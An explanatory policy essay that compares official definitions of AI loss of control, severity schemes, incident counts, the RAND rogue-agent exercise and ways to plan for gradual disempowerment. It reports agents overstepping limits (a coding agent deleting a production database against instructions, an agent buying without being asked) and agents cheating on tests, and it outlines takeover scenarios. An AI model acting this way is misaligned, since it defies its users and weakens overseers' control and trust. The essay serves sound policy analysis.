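A ban on superintelligence at least concerns something that a particular company would have to build. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is harder to define. So is a slow decline in people's influence over their own societies, with no single disaster to show that it has happened. Neither has an agreed measure, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do about both.

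### Two official definitions of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody is in charge of an AI system any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether control counted as lost when recovery was possible but ruinous. The 2026 definition includes such cases but sets no numerical threshold for "extremely costly".

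The EU's Code of Practice sets a much lower threshold for loss of control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code defines it as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't mention how much harm follows or whether people can regain control. Elsewhere the chapter lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as only a contributing characteristic of systemic risks, so a risk can qualify as systemic without it.

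*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, shows how much the two definitions differ. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both cases fit the Code's wording because neither user could reliably direct the system, but neither case comes close to the Safety Report's definition.

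Apollo doubts that the Code's drafters intended such a literal reading, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Apollo is probably right, but companies have to work this out for themselves. The literal reading is useful to a regulator who wants to learn from near misses, because it covers small failures, but an emergency planner needs a definition that excludes them.

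The definitions also differ on whether people can lose control by giving it away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and its chapter on human autonomy covers part of the passive kind. An official who read only the chapter on loss of control would find little about people gradually ceding control, which is what worries some researchers most.

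### Grading by severity and reversibility

Since loss of control can mean anything from an unwanted purchase to extinction, researchers have tried to divide it into grades. Apollo proposes three grades. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

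The boundary between the first two grades is about $1.4 billion in damage. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and Apollo adjusted that figure for inflation. To see what other writers meant by loss of control, Apollo's researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to about $550 trillion, all above the boundary, so Apollo concluded that "loss of control" should not cover today's incidents.

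Apollo says it grades events by severity and persistence, but it measured only one of the two. It could not find separate figures for persistence, so it used the same dollar estimate for both. The 12 scenarios therefore lie along a diagonal line, and the chart has no example of a severe harm that people could stop quickly or a mild one that they could never stop. Persistence refers to how hard a harm is to interrupt, which is different from how hard it is to undo. An AI that destroyed records within an hour might score low on persistence even if nobody could ever recover them.

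*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies loss of control by reversibility, separating cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. It divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI works against human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control because of how systems interact or how much people depend on them. It also defines three severity classes by the response an incident would justify. Class 0 calls for measures at a single data centre at most, Class 1 for significant restrictions on infrastructure, and Class 2 for widespread emergency shutdowns.

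These classes suit an emergency manager, who has to choose a response. They are less useful for deciding how bad an incident is, because the manager must already have judged its severity to know which response it justifies. The table applies the four schemes to some simple cases.

| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | European Commission | *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Gruetzemacher |
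|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database against instructions | No | Yes, read literally | Deviation | Below loss of control |
| Rogue agents do $30 billion of damage before engineers stop them at great cost | Yes | Yes | Bounded | Extremely costly |
| An AI that nobody can stop kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Strict | Impossible |
| People slowly hand most decisions to many AI systems | Only as passive loss | Doubtful, if they can still switch off each model | Left out | Accidental, "slow capture" |

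### What incident counts and cheating rates can show

Nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened, so people count smaller failures. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Such cases show that a kind of behaviour is possible, and their details can help other companies look for it in their own systems.

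The number 19 is much less informative. It has no denominator, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it represents one task in a thousand or one in a billion. It also includes only cases that OpenAI notices and decides to publish, so a company that published nothing would appear to have the best record. If people used the agents three times as much and OpenAI became twice as good at catching misbehaviour, the count would rise sixfold even if the agents behaved as before.

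Test results can be reported as rates because the total number of runs is known. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents that ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model. When every model faces the same tasks, a customer can compare them, and a developer can see whether a new version is better than the last.

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, but the model that cheated most isn't necessarily 80 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. According to the Safety Report, a severe loss of control would require an AI with the abilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A cheating rate is evidence about only one mild form of that propensity. A weak model that cheats constantly on small tasks may be less dangerous than a strong one that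 almost never cheats but has access to a power grid.

A perfect test record would not show that a model is safe. Suppose a tester runs a model 10,000 times and sees no catastrophe. With 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only rates above about three in 10,000, since a model with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of completing every run without one. If people then used the model a million times a day, the test result would still be compatible with 300 catastrophes a day, although other evidence makes such a rate absurd. Apollo Research similarly argues that a society cannot establish that it is safe from loss of control just because no incident has occurred.

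Both proxies also depend on people noticing misbehaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is getting more difficult.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the present evidence is about particular component abilities and does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. That is a fair account of what these numbers can support. The Safety Report went further in February 2026, judging that current systems posed no immediate risk of losing control, partly because agents could not work on their own for long enough. Agents can now complete tasks several times longer than they could then, so that part of its reasoning needs checking again.

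### Acting before anyone knows what happened

A definition is little use in an emergency if nobody can tell whether it applies. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the crisis game about a cyberattack of unknown origin, shows how this might happen. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October.

In the first turn, attackers had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Participants could not establish who was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that even the two human suspects, China and terrorists, required opposite responses, because a coalition against terrorists would ideally include China.

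Participants also lacked much of the other information they wanted. They did not know whether the attack was deliberate or an accident, or whether more attacks would follow. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. They wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines but did not know which those were, whether anyone could switch off only those, or what the shutdown would do to the economy.

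In the game's second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. They did not know what the agents wanted, and the agents did not communicate with them. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

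For a week, the participants could not tell whether they were facing a loss of control. The Safety Report's definition applies only if nobody controls the system, and a rogue agent and an agent working for a foreign government could do the same damage in the same way. The game's organisers eventually supplied the answer, but a real government might never get one. A plan that begins "in the event of loss of control" could therefore go unused during a loss of control. A safer plan would take effect in response to something people can see, such as simultaneous failures of machines in several countries, and begin with measures that make sense whoever is responsible.

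The exercise provides some evidence about what information officials would want. Smith and colleagues list three main priorities that participants identified: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The exercise provides no evidence of how likely such an attack is, or whether AI agents could really spread that far, because the organisers wrote the attack and the agents' spread into the scenario.

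### Harm without an event

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk leads to an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through less severe disruptions, which, in Chin's summary, gradually weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. That event might be one society would once have survived, such as a banking crisis or a disputed election.

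*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a decline that may not need a final event. Governments attend to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need people as staff and customers. If AI can do most of what people do, those incentives weaken. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* explains that in this account the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

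These two accounts create different problems for someone writing a definition. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in an event, so an observer could eventually say that it had happened, though too late to prevent it. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, there may be no particular day on which people lose their influence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difficulty when it tried to ask about AI takeover.

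Event-based definitions, including legal ones that depend on a single incident or a death toll, miss such harm for several reasons. Each step may be legal, voluntary and useful to the person who takes it. No single AI system or company causes the whole decline. People may still be able to switch off any one model, even if they could no longer manage with all of them off.

The speed of the change also matters, because annual reviews can miss a slow decline. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of important decisions in which people have a real say falls by 3 per cent a year. After 20 years it will be 54 per cent of its original level, and after 50 years 22 per cent. A government that acted only if the share fell by 10 per cent in a single year would never act. If it measured the fall from a fixed starting point instead, it would act in the fourth year. This is an easy improvement, although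 it assumes that someone can measure people's say in decisions.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests what such a measure could cover by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Control in this sense comes in degrees and can differ between groups of people. For example, a bank's AI might do exactly what its managers want while customers have no way to get a wrong loan decision reversed. A national average could hide this difference, so a planner would have to ask who is losing influence as well as how much.

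### Indicators that could mean something else

The Safety Report recommends that policymakers monitor AI adoption, changes in employment and wages across occupations, and the skills employers want. It proposes these indicators to help governments deal with labour market disruption, but they are also natural candidates for measuring a wider decline in people's influence, since paid work is a large part of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues go further and propose estimating human disempowerment itself.

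According to the Safety Report, the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by mid-2025. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on total employment, but other studies found fewer jobs for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. These early figures are hard to interpret because they are equally consistent with the first stage of disempowerment and with an ordinary new technology changing how people start their careers.

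Experiments on individuals have a similar problem. After several months of using AI, clinicians in one study cited in the Safety Report were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. Whether this is harmful depends on whether they will need to work without AI. People have lost many skills to machines, such as mental arithmetic, without losing control of their lives. The Safety Report acknowledges that there is too little long-term evidence to distinguish short-term adaptation from lasting changes in how people behave and make decisions.

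An indicator could move in the same direction in a good future and a bad one. If AI did most work and everyone owned a share of the profits, wages would fall as a proportion of national income while people became richer and freer. That proportion would also fall if a few companies kept the profits. To tell these futures apart, a planner would need to know who owned the AI and whether voters could still change the rules.

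This objection is strong against any single indicator, but weaker against testing whether people could still reverse the change. The clinical study did something similar by measuring performance after the AI was taken away. A hospital could do the same for a day each year, and a ministry could check whether its staff could still overrule an automated decision and carry out the alternative. A failure would show that the institution had become dependent, whatever the cause, but not that the dependence was a mistake, since people may reasonably choose to depend on something reliable.

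Some critics think the search for a measure is misguided. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties, in which nobody can calculate the probability or impact of a bad outcome, and that calling them "risks" hides this. Fry adds that risk calculations tend to reflect whose interests already matter most. Paz (2025), in the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects that companies adapt to whatever regulators measure, so a rule may move harm elsewhere while the figures improve. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an experiment and keep revising it. That is good advice, but regulators would still need to observe something to know when a rule needed revision.

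### Planning without a measure

A planner who accepts that there is no good measure still has several ways to proceed, and they suit different situations.

One way to handle a threat that has no agreed measure is to combine several weak indicators. An indicator that raises an alarm in 60 per cent of the cases in which people really are losing influence, and in 30 per cent of those in which they aren't, is of little use alone. But with five such indicators whose errors are independent, a planner who acts when at least three agree will catch 68 per cent of the real cases and have false alarms in only 16 per cent of the others. This improvement can disappear if the indicators share a cause of error. For example, a recession could shift wages, hiring and the skills that employers ask for all at once, so a planner should include some indicators that a recession would not affect, such as how often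 people successfully appeal against automated decisions.

This method is reasonable when harm develops slowly enough for people to check an alarm before responding, and when the first response is mild. It therefore suits gradual disempowerment much better than a sudden loss of control, which could be over before the next figures are published.

Scenario planning doesn't require a probability, only a sequence of events detailed enough for people to practise their decisions. The Robot Insurgency exercise took two hours and needed no preparation from participants, yet it revealed gaps that officials could start to fill, such as the lack of a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. Scenario planning is a sensible choice when an emergency would leave little time to think and several agencies would have to act together. Its weakness is that people prepare only for the scenarios they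 have imagined. It is also difficult to write a scenario about gradual harm in which anyone has to make a decision on a particular day, although Paz recommends simulations to see how companies and institutions might respond to a new rule over time.

Precautionary limits require even less knowledge. Companies that sign the EU's Code recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that they do not yet have the scientific data to assess fully. Apollo suggests applying the principle by restricting where people deploy an AI, which tools it can use and what it may do without approval, and by giving each system only the permissions its task requires. This avoids arguments about how capable or well behaved a model is. Some uses, such as those in the military or critical infrastructure, might not be worth the risk.

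Limits make the most sense when the harm would be hard to reverse, the limit is easy to lift, and inspectors can check whether companies comply. A rule that an agent may not transfer money without a person's approval meets all three conditions reasonably well. A halt to all AI development could be very costly, so a government would need stronger evidence for it. The Safety Report makes the same point about critical environments, where restricting AI may give up real benefits and allowing it may increase the risk.

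Approval rules may also weaken with use. The Safety Report describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. An official who has to approve hundreds of automated decisions a day might stop reading them. The rule would then appear to keep a person in control while influence passed to the AI. An inspector could test for this by inserting some obviously wrong decisions and counting how many the official rejects.

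Of the possible responses, general resilience depends least on knowing what will go wrong. Gruetzemacher argues that it is politically easier than slowing AI development, and that governments could begin at once with food supplies, medicines and backup power. It would also make other responses easier to use, because a leader who knows hospitals can survive a network shutdown is more likely to order one in time. Participants in the RAND exercise similarly wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

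Resilience is a good choice when planners disagree about the threat but agree about what they want to protect, and when the same preparations would help in an ordinary disaster. Gruetzemacher also hopes that better security could make some otherwise unrecoverable scenarios extremely damaging but recoverable. That is much less certain, because nobody has tested such defences against an AI far more capable than people. It is also hard to know when to stop, since a government can always add another backup.

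Resilience to a slow decline would mean keeping people able to run things themselves. Gruetzemacher groups this "slow capture" with accidental losses of control and recommends circuit-breakers for both, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. But a change that takes decades has no obvious point at which to trigger one. Hospitals, courts and companies would instead have to keep enough trained staff to work without AI, and pay for them every year. A company that did this would have higher costs than a rival that didn't, so few companies are likely to keep it up unless the law requires it or a government pays.
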